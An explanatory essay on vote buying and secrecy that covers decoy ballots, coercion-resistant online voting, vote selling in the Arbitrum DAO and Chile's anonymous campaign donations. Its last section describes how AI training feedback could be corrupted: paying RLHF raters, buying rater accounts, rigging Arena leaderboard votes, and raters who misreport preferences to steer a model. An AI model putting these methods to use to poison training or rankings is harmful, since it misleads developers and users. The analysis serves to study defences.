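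Sweden lets people who voted early cancel that vote by going to their polling station on election day. A voter who has sold a postal ballot can therefore take the money and vote again in private. The payer can respond by watching the polling station, but checking attendance takes more work than collecting envelopes.

*Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* proposes that election officials lower the price buyers will pay by sending out decoy ballots, which officials never count but a buyer cannot tell from real ones. If a real vote is worth 30 dollars to a buyer and one in three of the ballots on offer is a decoy, he should pay no more than 20 dollars for each. By the paper's calculations, a small number of well-placed decoys could greatly reduce a buyer's power.

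Voters would have to trust officials not to treat real ballots as decoys. Decoys also help less against threats than against bribes, because an employer or relative who watches someone fill in a ballot loses nothing if the ballot is a decoy.

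## Votes cast online: designs that leave no proof, and votes sold in public

Online voting has the same weakness as postal voting, because a payer can sit beside the voter. Observers can watch a ballot box and the count, but nobody can watch votes move through a computer. Online voters therefore want evidence that the system counted their votes correctly. This creates a new weakness, because they may be able to show the same evidence to a payer.

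Cryptographers have designed voting systems intended to give voters this evidence without giving them anything to sell. Some organisations run by cryptocurrency holders instead publish every vote, and their members can sell votes openly.

### Three levels of secrecy

Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, define three properties, each stronger than the one before:

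- Ballot secrecy, which they call ballot privacy, means that the election reveals nothing about how anyone voted beyond what people can work out from the announced result.
- Receipt-freeness means that voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they cooperate with a payer and break the system's rules to produce a proof.
- Coercion resistance means that voters can vote as they like without the person giving them orders being able to tell whether they obeyed.

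A system that encrypts votes can provide ballot secrecy without receipt-freeness. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) explains a common method, ElGamal encryption, using very small numbers. Suppose a vote for A is 0 and a vote for B is 1. The voter's computer picks a secret random number r and publishes the remainders when 5^r and 5^vote × 8^r are each divided by 23. If r is 3, a vote for A becomes the pair (10, 6) and a vote for B becomes (10, 7). With numbers hundreds of digits long, an outsider could not tell which vote a pair contains. Officials with the key can combine all the pairs and decrypt only the total.

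But a voter who knows r can tell the payer that it was 3. The payer repeats the calculation, finds that only a vote for B gives (10, 7), and knows that the voter kept the bargain, while the vote stays secret from everyone else.

Prêt à Voter, which uses paper ballots and a computer count, is receipt-free but not coercion-resistant. Each ballot lists the candidates in a random order. The voter marks a box, destroys the part with the names and keeps the slip with the mark. The slip might show that the voter chose the second box, but not which candidate was listed beside it.

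An employer can still randomize workers' votes, without learning how anyone voted, by ordering everyone to mark the first box and then inspecting the slips. Suppose 100 workers would have voted 80 to 20 for A. If they all mark the first box on randomly ordered ballots, each candidate gets about 50 votes, and A loses a 60-vote lead.

Coercion resistance also covers orders not to vote or to hand over the card or password needed to vote. Bernhard and colleagues mention an election in the Dominican Republic in which people openly sold their voting credentials, even though everyone voted at polling stations. They add that no system can protect a voter whom the payer watches for the whole voting period.

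### Evidence that a payer cannot use

A voting system is easy to build if it only has to keep votes secret or only has to let voters check the count. If everyone signs their ballot, anyone can check the count, but no vote is secret. A sealed machine that announces only the winner keeps every vote secret, but voters can't check that the result is correct.

Keeler and Smyth distinguish two checks that voters want. Individual verifiability lets voters check that officials collected their ballot, and universal verifiability lets anyone check that the result matches the collected ballots. Encryption allows both without anyone having to open a ballot. Officials post the encrypted ballots on a public list, where each voter can look for their own, and then publish a mathematical proof that the total is right.

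Voters also want to know that the computer encrypted the vote they chose. If it encrypted a vote for B instead of A, the voter would still find the ballot on the list. The cryptographer Josh Benaloh devised a test for this. The voter asks the machine to encrypt a vote and only then decides whether to cast it or test it. In a test, the machine must reveal how it encrypted the vote, and the voter cannot cast that ballot.

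A payer gains nothing from seeing a test, because a tested ballot is not counted. If voters test half of the encrypted ballots at random, a machine that changes ten votes has less than one chance in a thousand of going undetected. But this works only if enough voters test their ballots, and Bernhard and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on how to persuade them.

Publishing ballots as evidence can also make paper votes easier to sell. Suppose voters rank ten candidates, and officials publish every ballot so that the public can repeat the count. If a payer wants votes for candidate B, there are 362,880 ways to rank B first and order the other nine. The payer can give each seller a different order and look for it among the published ballots. This is known as the Italian attack, after a practice once common in Sicily. When a ballot covers several contests, officials can prevent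 the attack by publishing each contest separately, but they have to publish a ranking whole.

### Fake credentials

Voters at home have no official to send the payer away. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, let them deceive the payer instead. Their design works like this:

1. The voter registers in private and gets a credential, which is a long secret number. The public roll contains an encrypted copy of it.
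2. The voter makes up a fake credential that looks just like the real one.
3. When the payer arrives, the voter hands over the fake credential or uses it to vote for B. The system accepts the ballot as usual.
4. Later, when alone, the voter votes for A with the real credential.
5. After voting ends, officials shuffle the encrypted ballots so that nobody can trace them. They compare the encrypted credentials with the roll without opening either, discard the ballots with fake credentials, and publish a proof that they did so correctly.

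The payer may learn how many ballots the officials discarded, but not whether the one he paid for was among them. So the voter can keep the money and vote for A, as in a polling booth.

Unlike an ordinary secret ballot, the design also makes abstention buying harder. The ballots carry no names, so the payer can't tell whether a voter he paid to stay away has voted.

The voter has to be alone twice, once to register and once to vote. Ballots must also arrive anonymously, and enough of the officials must be honest, since together they could work out which credentials are real. The original design was also too slow for a large election because it compared every ballot with every other one, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million ballots.

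*TRIP* (2022) describes a registration office where a machine in a private booth gives each voter one real credential and as many fakes as they want. On the way out, the voter shows an official any one of them, so the official does not learn which is real. A payer can demand every credential a voter has, but he doesn't know how many there are. Voters who expect someone to control them after they leave can cast a standing vote in the booth instead of taking a real credential.

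The same credentials can last for several elections, which makes the visit less of a burden. But voters have to remember which one is real, perhaps for years. If they use a fake by mistake, the system cannot warn them, because a payer could then learn from the same warning that he had bought a fake. Researchers testing the system in *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) called the fakes "test credentials" so that people would not think there was something wrong with having them.

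Voters' own devices can sometimes recreate the proof that these designs are meant to remove.

### Votes that replace earlier ones

Estonia, which has held elections online since 2005, uses a simpler method. People vote with their national identity card or phone and can vote again as often as they like, but only the last vote counts. As with early votes in Sweden, a voter can take the payer's money and then vote again in private.

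Letting people vote again needs no fake credentials, and most people can understand it. It also limits how many votes one agent can buy. An agent who spends ten minutes in each home could watch 60 people vote in ten hours. If they can all vote again, he can be sure only of the people who are with him when voting closes.

The voter needs time alone between the payer's visit and the end of voting, and still needs the identity card. A payer can therefore visit in the last few minutes or keep the card until the poll closes. Keeping someone's card is more conspicuous than watching them vote, and the voter may need it for other things, but neither would do much to stop an abusive relative in the same house.

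Officials also have to hide that somebody voted twice. If the public list showed two ballots from the same person, the payer would know that the voter had probably cheated him. But voters want evidence that officials removed only the ballots that later ones replaced. This is the same conflict between evidence and secrecy, and officials need something like the shuffling in the credential design to resolve it.

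A related proposal, *Caveat coercitor*, lets people cast several votes with one credential and treats this as evidence of coercion. It protects each voter less, but officials can roughly estimate how much coercion there was and decide whether to trust the result.

### Decoy ballots

Officials can mix uncounted decoy ballots with real ones in online voting as well as postal voting. A vote buyer uses up some of his budget on every decoy he buys.

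Decoys can waste a larger share of a vote buyer's money than their share of all ballots, because people who know they hold one lose nothing by selling it. Suppose there are 1,000 real ballots and 500 decoys, and all 500 decoy holders offer to sell for 20 dollars, but only 200 of the real voters do. Five of every seven ballots on offer are then decoys. A buyer who spends 2,000 dollars on 100 ballots gets about 29 real votes, which cost him about 70 dollars each.

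This assumes that the payer offers everyone the same price and buys at random. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (2017) shows that he may be able to spend much less on decoys and most of his money on real ballots if voters belong to separate groups and he can commit to his offers in advance. A payer whom nobody trusts would find it hard to make such a commitment, so decoys probably work better against a stranger than against an established party machine. They also do little to stop a payer with an unlimited budget.

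### The Arbitrum sale

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Members usually get one vote for each digital token they hold. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAOs together held more than 22 billion dollars in August 2024 and that individual votes are usually public.

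The Arbitrum DAO governs Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Holders of its ARB token can vote or delegate their votes to someone else while keeping the token. LobbyFi pays people to delegate to it and sells the combined votes. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes two ways of selling them. A buyer can pay a fixed price for the whole bloc, or supporters and opponents of a proposal can bid against each other. If the bids are too low, LobbyFi abstains.

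In April 2025 the Arbitrum DAO was choosing three of 12 candidates for a committee that oversees its operating company. A user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether, or about 10,000 dollars, for 19.3 million votes for one candidate, Joseph Schiarizzi, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*.

That is 1,930 votes for a dollar. The buyer paid around 0.15 percent of the 6.5 million dollars that the tokens behind the votes were worth. In another sale, the buyer paid less than 150 dollars for 20.1 million votes.

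Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes. The purchase put him in the top five, according to *DAO Discussion*, a debate on Arbitrum's forum, but he lost because only the top three got seats. A seat paid nearly 100,000 dollars over a year, including a possible bonus, so a candidate could profit from spending 10,000 dollars on votes that raised the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

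Votes were cheap because holders gave up almost nothing by selling them. ARB holders get no share of the network's revenue, and someone with a few thousand tokens is very unlikely to decide an election. Sellers also kept their tokens and could stop delegating at any time. Fábrega and colleagues prove that the risk of widespread bribery rises as control of a DAO becomes more evenly spread. Someone with 30 percent of the tokens would bear much of the loss from a bad decision and would want a lot of money to vote for it, while thousands of small holders would each bear very little of that loss.

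The buyer also did not need to check how thousands of sellers voted, because the sellers had already given their votes to LobbyFi, which cast them all together. This was like buying a stack of blank postal ballots, and a secret ballot would not have prevented it.

### The case for a visible market

LobbyFi defended itself by saying that it announces which votes are for sale and at what price, and gives others time to respond. It described the existing system as a "7-party plutocracy", since a few large delegates already controlled many of the votes. Supporters add that selling votes puts otherwise idle tokens to use.

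One group of delegates wrote in *DAO Discussion* that openness had let them see who bought the votes and for whom. Others thought a ban would push buyers into private deals, since anyone could bribe a large delegate without LobbyFi's help. They were probably right that a ban would be hard to enforce. A private buyer could check a delegate's vote in the public record, much as an English agent could check a poll book, and could pay from an account with no name on it.

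Opponents worried that members would stop accepting the DAO's decisions if people could buy them. Some argued that the purchase broke the spirit of the DAO's code of conduct, which was meant to keep elections fair. LobbyFi's safeguards also depended on its own staff, who set the prices, decided which votes to sell, and could refuse to sell votes on a proposal they thought dangerous. Buyers of 19.3 million votes would therefore need approval from LobbyFi, but not from the people whose votes were being sold.

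A later purchase tested whether publicity was enough. In late 2025 blockful, a company that studies the security of DAOs, paid 1.4 ether for LobbyFi's votes in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council. Nine of the council's 12 members can together make emergency changes to the network. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the company announced the purchase, called it a stress test and said it would resign if it won.

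Blockful did not win. Entropy, a firm that advises the DAO, said delegates who still had votes to cast had pushed it out of the top six. Visibility helped, because those delegates knew about the purchase in time to act. But blockful had announced the purchase itself, and one delegate pointed out that a real attacker might not. An attacker might also choose a proposal that few people were following, rather than a contested election.

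Low turnout makes such an attack easier. In an example from Fábrega and colleagues, half of all tokens go unused, and a bloc with 12.6 percent of all tokens can defeat a proposal that the other voters favour by two to one.

### What Arbitrum has done since

The DAO responded to the April sale by dropping a rule, in place since November 2024, that candidates who voted for themselves should spread their votes fairly across the open seats. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* argued in 2025 that the rule had become impossible to enforce. A candidate could send money to a new account and buy votes from there, while candidates who followed the rule were at a disadvantage. The DAO went back to letting candidates cast all their votes for themselves, provided they disclosed it.

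One group of delegates had proposed limiting how many votes a delegate could give to any one candidate. With a limit of 10 million, LobbyFi could have given Schiarizzi only about half of its bloc. But a seller could get around the limit by dividing the votes between two accounts. Arbitrum DAO's *The ArbitrumDAO Code of Conduct* (2026) and *The ArbitrumDAO's Procedures* (2026), both approved that April, include neither such a limit nor a ban on buying votes. A July amendment to the code dealt with comments written by AI.

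The DAO has also tried shielded voting, which hides votes until an election ends, and used it in the April 2025 election. Shielding keeps a payer from following the count and buying just enough votes to win, as Stracey's supporters could in Norwich. But all votes become public afterward, so the payer can still check how a seller voted before paying.

Shielding became optional in 2026. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026) reported that 52 percent of votes in shielded elections arrived in the last 24 hours, compared with 42 percent in public ones. Large delegates were mainly responsible for this difference. Entropy thought well-connected delegates might be better at guessing the hidden totals, which would give them an advantage.

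The committee's next election, in July 2026, again used shielded voting. According to *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)* (2026), members would earn 7,500 dollars a month, plus a possible bonus of 100,000 ARB. Several delegates explained on the forum exactly how they had divided their votes.

They had good reason to, because much of their voting power belonged to other people. Like a legislator's constituents, token holders need to know how a delegate voted to decide whether to keep that delegate. If the DAO hid votes permanently, private bribes would be harder to enforce, but holders would lose this check. LobbyFi could still sell votes as long as holders could delegate them.

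## Hiding donors from politicians: the secret ballot applied to money

Politicians can trade favours for campaign money, much as voters can trade votes for cash. An executive might give 5,000 dollars, and the politician might later grant a meeting or support a tax break. In the United States the usual remedy is to publish donors' names. In 1998 the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Jeremy Bulow proposed the opposite, a "donation booth" that would hide donors from the politicians they support. Ayres and the law professor Bruce Ackerman developed the plan in their 2002 book *Voting with Dollars*. Chile enacted a similar system in 2003 and abolished it in 2016.

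The secret ballot keeps a vote buyer from checking whether the voter kept the bargain. A politician's side of a deal with a donor has to stay visible because, as Dal Bó argued, constituents need to see how their legislators vote. A donation booth therefore keeps the politician from checking whether the donor paid.

### How the booth would work

*Should Campaign Donors Be Identified?* (Ayres, 2001) sets out rules that would bar candidates from accepting cash or cheques. Donors would instead post their gifts to a blind trust, an account whose managers are independent of the candidate. Every week or two, the managers would tell the candidate how much had come in. Donors could get proof that they had given 200 dollars, but never that they had given more. Anyone could still tell the candidate they had given any amount, even if they had given nothing.

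Suppose 20 executives each say they gave 5,000 dollars, but the trust reports only 40,000. At most eight of them can be telling the truth. The candidate doesn't know which eight, and so can credit each executive with only 2,000 dollars on average.

Further rules keep donors from proving what they gave:

- Donors can secretly cancel a gift within ten days, or five in the 2002 book. A cashed cheque therefore proves nothing, and neither does letting a campaign official watch the donor post it.
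- The trust passes on large gifts in pieces of random size over a period of time. Otherwise the candidate could watch the total jump after a donor announced a gift, or recognise an unusual amount such as 4,137 dollars.
- Tickets to a fundraising dinner cannot cost more than the dinner.
- Donors must post their own cheques, so that nobody can collect a bundle of them and take the credit.

The trust's records would become public after about ten years, so that donors could check where their money had gone. The 2002 book also proposed limits on gifts. *What Ails Us?* (BeVier, 2003) gives these as 5,000 dollars for a House candidate and 100,000 dollars for a presidential candidate.

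### The argument and a laboratory test

The case for the booth depends on four premises:

1. Politicians do favours for donors because they know who has paid.
2. The trust's reports do not reveal who has paid.
3. People who have not paid will often claim that they have.
4. Donors have no other good way to show a politician what they have spent.

If all four hold, a gift no longer buys a favour, and people who want favours will stop giving. Supporters also have to show that this benefit outweighs what voters lose by not knowing who the donors are.

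Fang, Shapiro and Zillante (2014) tested the first premise in *An Experimental Study of Alternative Campaign Finance Systems*. One participant played a candidate who chose a policy between 0 and 300, and one to three others could pay to improve the candidate's chance of winning. When candidates knew who had given what, they moved their policies towards their donors' wishes. When donors were anonymous, they gave less, and larger gifts did not get them policies they liked better. By the researchers' measure, anonymous donations left society better off than no donations when there were one or two donors, but worse off when there were three.

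However, the candidates in the anonymous version did not know what policies their donors wanted either. Real politicians usually know what an oil company wants. The experiment therefore supports hiding both the gift and the donor's wishes, but a donation booth can hide only the gift.

### What a candidate can learn from the total

A total hides individual gifts only if there are enough of them. Suppose three donors tell a candidate that they have given $5,000, $3,000 and $1,200, and the trust reports $9,200. The candidate can be fairly sure that all three told the truth. Paying out the money in random installments hides the match for a while, but if nobody else gives, the total at the end of the campaign will still be $9,200.

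In *Response to Voting with Dollars*, Wertheimer and Edsall (2003) expected donors to find other kinds of proof, such as records leaked by officials or gifts certified by the donors' accountants. Ackerman and Ayres reply that the American tax authority already keeps hundreds of millions of transactions confidential. That is a fair answer about leaks by officials, but taxpayers rarely want strangers to see their returns, while a donor buying a favour wants the politician to see the gift.

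### Whether donors would lie

The political scientist Kenneth Mayer argues in *Answering Ayres* (2001) that donors would mostly tell the truth and politicians would mostly believe them. He writes that lobbyists and politicians deal with each other for years, and that a lobbyist caught lying loses all credibility. Publishing the records after ten years would expose every false claim. Some would come out sooner, for instance if someone claimed to have given $100,000 to a candidate who had raised only $50,000.

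The compliance condition for a voter paid in advance, pf ≥ c, shows how strong this objection is. For a donor, c is the cost of the gift, f is what the donor loses if the politician discovers a lie, and p is the chance of discovery. If the gift costs 5,000 dollars and the favour is worth a million, a one in 200 chance of discovery is enough to make honesty the better choice, compared with one in four for the voter in the earlier example. Wertheimer and Edsall quote the chairman of the toy company Hasbro, who testified that many executives saw large political gifts as a good investment given the possible benefits. If he was right, even a small chance of discovery would outweigh the money a donor could save by lying.

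Ackerman and Ayres accept that candidates would believe their close friends. They reply that most large donors are business executives who hardly know the candidate, and that once the donations these people claim to have made add up to far more than the candidate received, the candidate will doubt all of them. This reply assumes that many people would lie, which is the point in dispute. It works better for people who give because a politician has threatened them, since they want to be left alone and would be glad to keep the money and say they gave it.

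### Spending outside the booth

Donors could also pay for their own advertisements, a right the U.S. Constitution protects. Ayres conceded that some would, but expected total spending to fall. Candidates value such advertisements less than donations because they cannot control them, and someone who used to give $10,000 cannot buy an effective television campaign with that amount. He also relied on laws that restricted political spending by companies and unions, but the Supreme Court struck these down in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010).

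Ackerman and Ayres would also require a blind trust for donations to groups that campaign for a candidate. Wertheimer and Edsall answer that a group can reveal its source of money without naming anyone. If injury lawyers set up a group that runs a powerful campaign, the candidate knows that injury lawyers helped. Very rich donors can be even easier to identify. It was widely known that Elon Musk had founded America PAC, so a donation booth would hardly have hidden his support from Donald Trump.

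### What voters lose

Many voters judge candidates by their supporters. Mayer points out that someone who knows whether a candidate's money comes from a gun-rights group or a gun-control group can guess a lot about the candidate's policies. Published records also help outsiders enforce the law. American parties had to start disclosing the large gifts they raised outside the federal limits in 1991, and Wertheimer and Edsall credit these disclosures with helping to get such gifts banned in 2002. They fear that a donation booth that failed to keep donations secret from politicians would be worse than either public disclosure or a booth that worked, because politicians would know who gave to them but voters wouldn't.

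In *The Secret Refund Booth*, Ackerman and Ayres (2006) reply that few voters look at the lists, and that politicians already know much more than the lists contain. In George W. Bush's 2000 campaign, fundraisers told donors to write an industry code on their contributions, such as 1178 for electric utilities. The campaign published donors' names as the law required but refused to say how much had come in under each code. Ackerman and Ayres conclude that candidates should know no more about their donors than the public does. The rule is appealing, but the booth satisfies it only if donors cannot convince candidates in private that they gave.

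### The secret refund

American reformers were unwilling to give up published names, so in 2006 Ackerman and Ayres suggested a compromise. The election commission would publish every gift immediately, and donors would then have five business days to ask secretly for some or all of their money back. The candidate would learn only the total refunded. Voters would get a complete list of people who might have bought influence, although some people on it would have taken their money back.

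The plan is strongest against threats. A politician can frighten an executive into giving $5,000 but cannot stop the executive from getting it back. Employees whose boss tells them to support a candidate could also get their money back. A company can buy a favour from one politician and be afraid of another, so rich donors can be both powerful enough to buy Congress and weak enough for Congress to bully, though Mayer had found that description odd.

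The refund option works less well against bribery, because donors may feel bound to honor a gift that everyone can see. If donors take back only 50,000 dollars of every million, a candidate can treat a published gift of 5,000 dollars as worth 4,750, much as under ordinary disclosure. Ackerman and Ayres could not predict how many donors would ask for refunds, and they continued to prefer the donation booth. They also admitted that politicians in office could still see who had given to their challengers and punish those donors.

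### Chile's reserved donations

Chile's law followed two corruption scandals and owed much to Salvador Valdés Prieto, an economist at a Santiago research centre. It let people and companies give openly or through a "reserved" channel run by the electoral service. Sáez Rojas (2009), in *Partieron las donaciones de empresas a los candidatos*, describes how reserved gifts worked:

1. The donor paid money into the electoral service's bank account.
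2. The donor or a company representative went to the service's office and used a computer to divide the money among candidates and parties. Officials had covered the windows of the room.
3. Each week the service added up the gifts to each candidate and transferred the total.
4. It held back part of each gift for a later transfer, so that the candidate could not match the total to a donor's claim.

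Donors also wanted to be sure that nobody had diverted their money. Ackerman and Ayres had suggested that the screen show the candidate's balance, so that donors could watch it rise. Valdés Prieto (2004), in *Garantías de Fiel Destino para las Donaciones Reservadas*, noticed that a candidate could use this display to check whether a donor had given. A trusted helper could make the smallest permitted gift, about 340,000 pesos, and watch from another terminal at an agreed time to see whether the balance rose by the amount the donor had promised. Two helpers could check a gift of 51 million pesos to a party by viewing its balance just before and just after the gift. Valdés Prieto proposed allowing each donor only one visit, letting only one person see a balance at a time, and adding random delays.

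Donors could use even a complaint form as proof of a donation. A donor could give correctly, file a complaint naming the candidate, withdraw it, and show the candidate copies of the complaint and the withdrawal. Chile's officials faced the same problem as the designers of online voting systems.

In the 2005 campaign, reserved gifts supplied about 27 percent of campaign resources, including free television time, while open gifts supplied 4 percent. Valdés Prieto (2022) reports in *Fortalecer el financiamiento ciudadano de la política* that at least half of the reserved money arrived among enough other gifts to hide its source. Most of the money hidden this way went to presidential campaigns and parties. The system failed for parliamentary candidates, who often received too few gifts in a week to hide who gave them. Valdés Prieto had an interest in defending his own scheme, so his admission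 of this failure is more believable. He also took politicians' attempt in 2005 to abolish the random holdback as a sign that it was working, but candidates may have just wanted their money sooner.

Donors could still tell politicians about their gifts, though they couldn't prove them. Sáez Rojas reports that campaign advisers met companies and agreed on gifts by word of honour, with no way to confirm that the money had arrived. Companies had distributed reserved money only 237 times at the previous election, so fundraisers could probably keep track of who had promised what. Mayer had predicted this kind of trust between regular partners.

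Money also reached politicians outside the system. The encyclopedia article *SQM case* reports that politicians, their advisers and relatives allegedly wrote false invoices, which the mining company SQM paid, and that the money went to political parties. Prosecutors accused the financial group Penta of similar offences. Companies may have avoided the reserved channel because it hid their gifts from the politicians they wanted to influence, whereas a politician who supplied an invoice knew who paid it. But companies could also use false invoices to evade taxes and donation limits, so the invoices are weak evidence that the reserved channel had made bribery harder.

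The secrecy did little to raise public confidence. In polls by Valdés Prieto's research centre, the share of Chileans who thought candidates generally used illegal funding rose from 68 percent in 2002 to 73 percent in 2006. Camacho Cepeda (2015), in *Financiamiento de los procesos electorales*, argued that voters had grounds for distrust because they were told so little about donors. A new law, dated April 2016 (Diario Oficial, 2017), ended the system. It required candidates and parties to disclose all but small donations (Chile Transparente) and barred companies from giving (Fundación Jaime Guzmán, *Manual del Candidato 2017*, 2017).

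### Why a gift is harder to hide than a vote

Wertheimer and Edsall doubted the comparison with the secret ballot from the start. Someone buying an election usually has to check how a large number of people voted, with each vote worth very little, but a politician selling access can raise a lot of money from a few donors.

| | A vote at a polling station | A campaign gift |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Always one | Anything up to the legal limit |
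| Number needed | Often hundreds or thousands | Sometimes only a few |
| Records | Usually none that the voter can show | Kept by the donor's bank and the trust |
| Substitutes | Few that affect the count as directly | Advertisements, fundraising and secret payments |

A ballot adds one to a candidate's total whoever casts it, so it cannot stand out as a large or unusual gift can. These differences suggest when anonymity can disrupt a trade:

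- There are many contributions, and none is large or unusual enough to identify.
- The people making the bargain cannot get proof from records, witnesses or officials.
- Someone who has not kept the bargain has good reason to claim otherwise, and other evidence does not expose the lie.
- Nobody can easily deliver the same benefit in a way that the other side can see.

Secrecy also has to do enough good to justify withholding the information from everyone else who would use it. Voters have more need to know who paid for a campaign than how their neighbours voted.

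Valdés Prieto tried to meet the first of these conditions by increasing the number of gifts. He proposed letting people give small sums at cash machines and making candidates wait for their money until enough gifts had accumulated. In 2009 he cited a survey in which 4 percent of Chileans, about 280,000 people, were willing to donate to campaigns. Only an estimated 2,400 had donated at the previous election.

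## Could AI feedback be made impossible to sell?

Ratings of a chatbot's answers resemble votes more than campaign donations do, because each rating is small and developers collect many of them. Anyone who wants a model to recommend a product or take a political side has a reason to pay its raters. A secret ballot for raters might make such payments as unreliable as it makes bribes to voters. It would probably work best where thousands of people rate the same subject. It would do little where only a few do, and it would not stop anyone from paying the developer instead.

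### From comparisons to a model's behaviour

AI feedback means human ratings, comparisons or comments that developers use to train or steer a model. Developers often use it in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which usually works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called the reward model, which can give any answer a score.
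4. The developer trains the original model to write answers that get high scores.

A formula links the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a rater chooses A with probability

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about headaches. Answer A recommends the cheapest pill and answer B recommends a particular brand. If 60 raters choose A, the formula fits best when A's score is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the brand's maker pays 15 of those 60 to switch, B gets 55 choices and its score is higher by about 0.20. The developer then trains the model to recommend the brand.

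The reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated, so the 15 switched choices might affect what the model recommends for a sore back. Unlike a vote, which counts in one election, a rating can influence answers to questions the rater never saw.

The formula assumes that all raters share the same preferences. In practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. If one rater keeps disagreeing with the rest, the developer cannot tell from that alone whether the rater is careless, has unusual opinions or took a bribe.

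Some raters now write training material as well as choosing between answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a writer called Katya who worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. A payer might gain more from buying one line in such a list than from buying dozens of comparisons, because the developer can apply that line to many answers.

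### Who could be paid

A payer could bribe the raters, the companies that employ them, ordinary users whose opinions a developer collects, or the developer itself.

Most professional raters already work for money and follow instructions about what to prefer. A developer who pays a lawyer to pick the more accurate legal advice isn't corrupting anyone. A corrupt payment would come from someone else, without the developer's knowledge, much like a bribe to an employee. Feedback is more like voting when a developer asks members of the public what they want from a model.

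Better-paid raters are more expensive to bribe because they lose more if they are dismissed. Recruiters advertise 400 dollars an hour for civil rights lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If such a lawyer expects another 50 hours of work, worth 20,000 dollars, and thinks a false rating has a 1 percent chance of getting them dismissed, their expected loss is 200 dollars. A smaller bribe would not tempt them. For a rater who earns 15 dollars an hour and faces the same risk over the same hours, the expected loss is 7.50 dollars.

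Raters often do not know whose model they are training. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". This secrecy gives some protection, because a briber who wants to change a particular model can't easily find out which raters to pay, but clients' names do leak. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that the rating company Outlier does not name its clients, yet documents indicate that they include Google and Meta.

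Many data workers also sign agreements not to reveal anything about their work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*. Such an agreement bans disclosure but falls short of mandatory secrecy, because a rater willing to break the rules by taking a bribe can still show the payer a rating.

AlgorithmWatch also found a black market in rater accounts, including accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. The buyers seem mostly to want European wages for work they do elsewhere. But someone who wanted to influence a model could buy accounts there too. Like a buyer of blank postal ballots, he would not have to verify how anyone else had filled them in, because he would enter the ratings himself.

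### Votes in a public ranking

Ordinary users already vote on AI models. On Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that users have cast more than 10 million votes, and that Arena earns money at a rate of 100 million dollars a year by selling analysis drawn from its users to AI companies and other businesses. A company that buys this analysis may well change its models in response, so the votes can matter even if nobody trains on them directly.

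Two studies suggest that a ranking of this kind can be easy to manipulate. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about a thousand votes could change the order in a simulated copy of Arena without proper defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found, in tests on about 1.7 million past votes, that adding a few hundred new ones could raise a model's position. Arena then worked with the first study's researchers on defences such as required logins and limits on how fast people can vote, so neither figure is a good guide to how hard manipulation would be today.

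People can now bet on the ranking too. The prediction market Polymarket has a contract that pays according to which company is in first place on Arena at the end of 2026 (Polymarket Explorer, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*). Someone who holds the contract has an outcome-contingent payment, because they gain if the company they bet on wins, whoever casts the votes. They need no connection with the company.

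*Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, a firm that sells bot detection, reports no proven case of this on Arena, but it describes a suspicious case on the music service Spotify. In June 2026 a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's US chart while people were betting on whether it would. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial plays and moved the song to fourth place, but the market had already paid out. Nobody has proved that a bettor was responsible.

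A ranking can also mislead when every vote is honest. A company that tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, the AI company Cohere and elsewhere concluded that Arena favoured a few large companies, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. They wanted Arena to limit how many versions a company could submit at once and to keep every tested version visible, The Decoder reports. Arena rejected the study.

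### Raters who want to steer the model

Raters may have reasons to lie even if nobody pays them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about how the finished model behaves and misreport their preferences to influence it.

One of their examples has two raters and two answers. In everyday terms, suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A is worth 1 in total to the two raters and B is worth 0.75, so the developer should choose A.

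Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy. A then appears to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. The first rater gains 0.25 by lying, which leaves the second with nothing.

The harm can be much worse than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing training method, a single dishonest rater can make the model almost worthless to the group, even when a nearly ideal model was available, by exaggerating a preference about a quality nobody cares about. They call the possible harm "arbitrarily large" in the published abstract. This is a worst-case result, not a measurement of any real chatbot.

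It also depends on raters being able to exaggerate. A rater who can only pick A or B signals a strong preference for one by picking it very consistently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that if raters can change which answer they choose but cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which raters gain nothing by lying.

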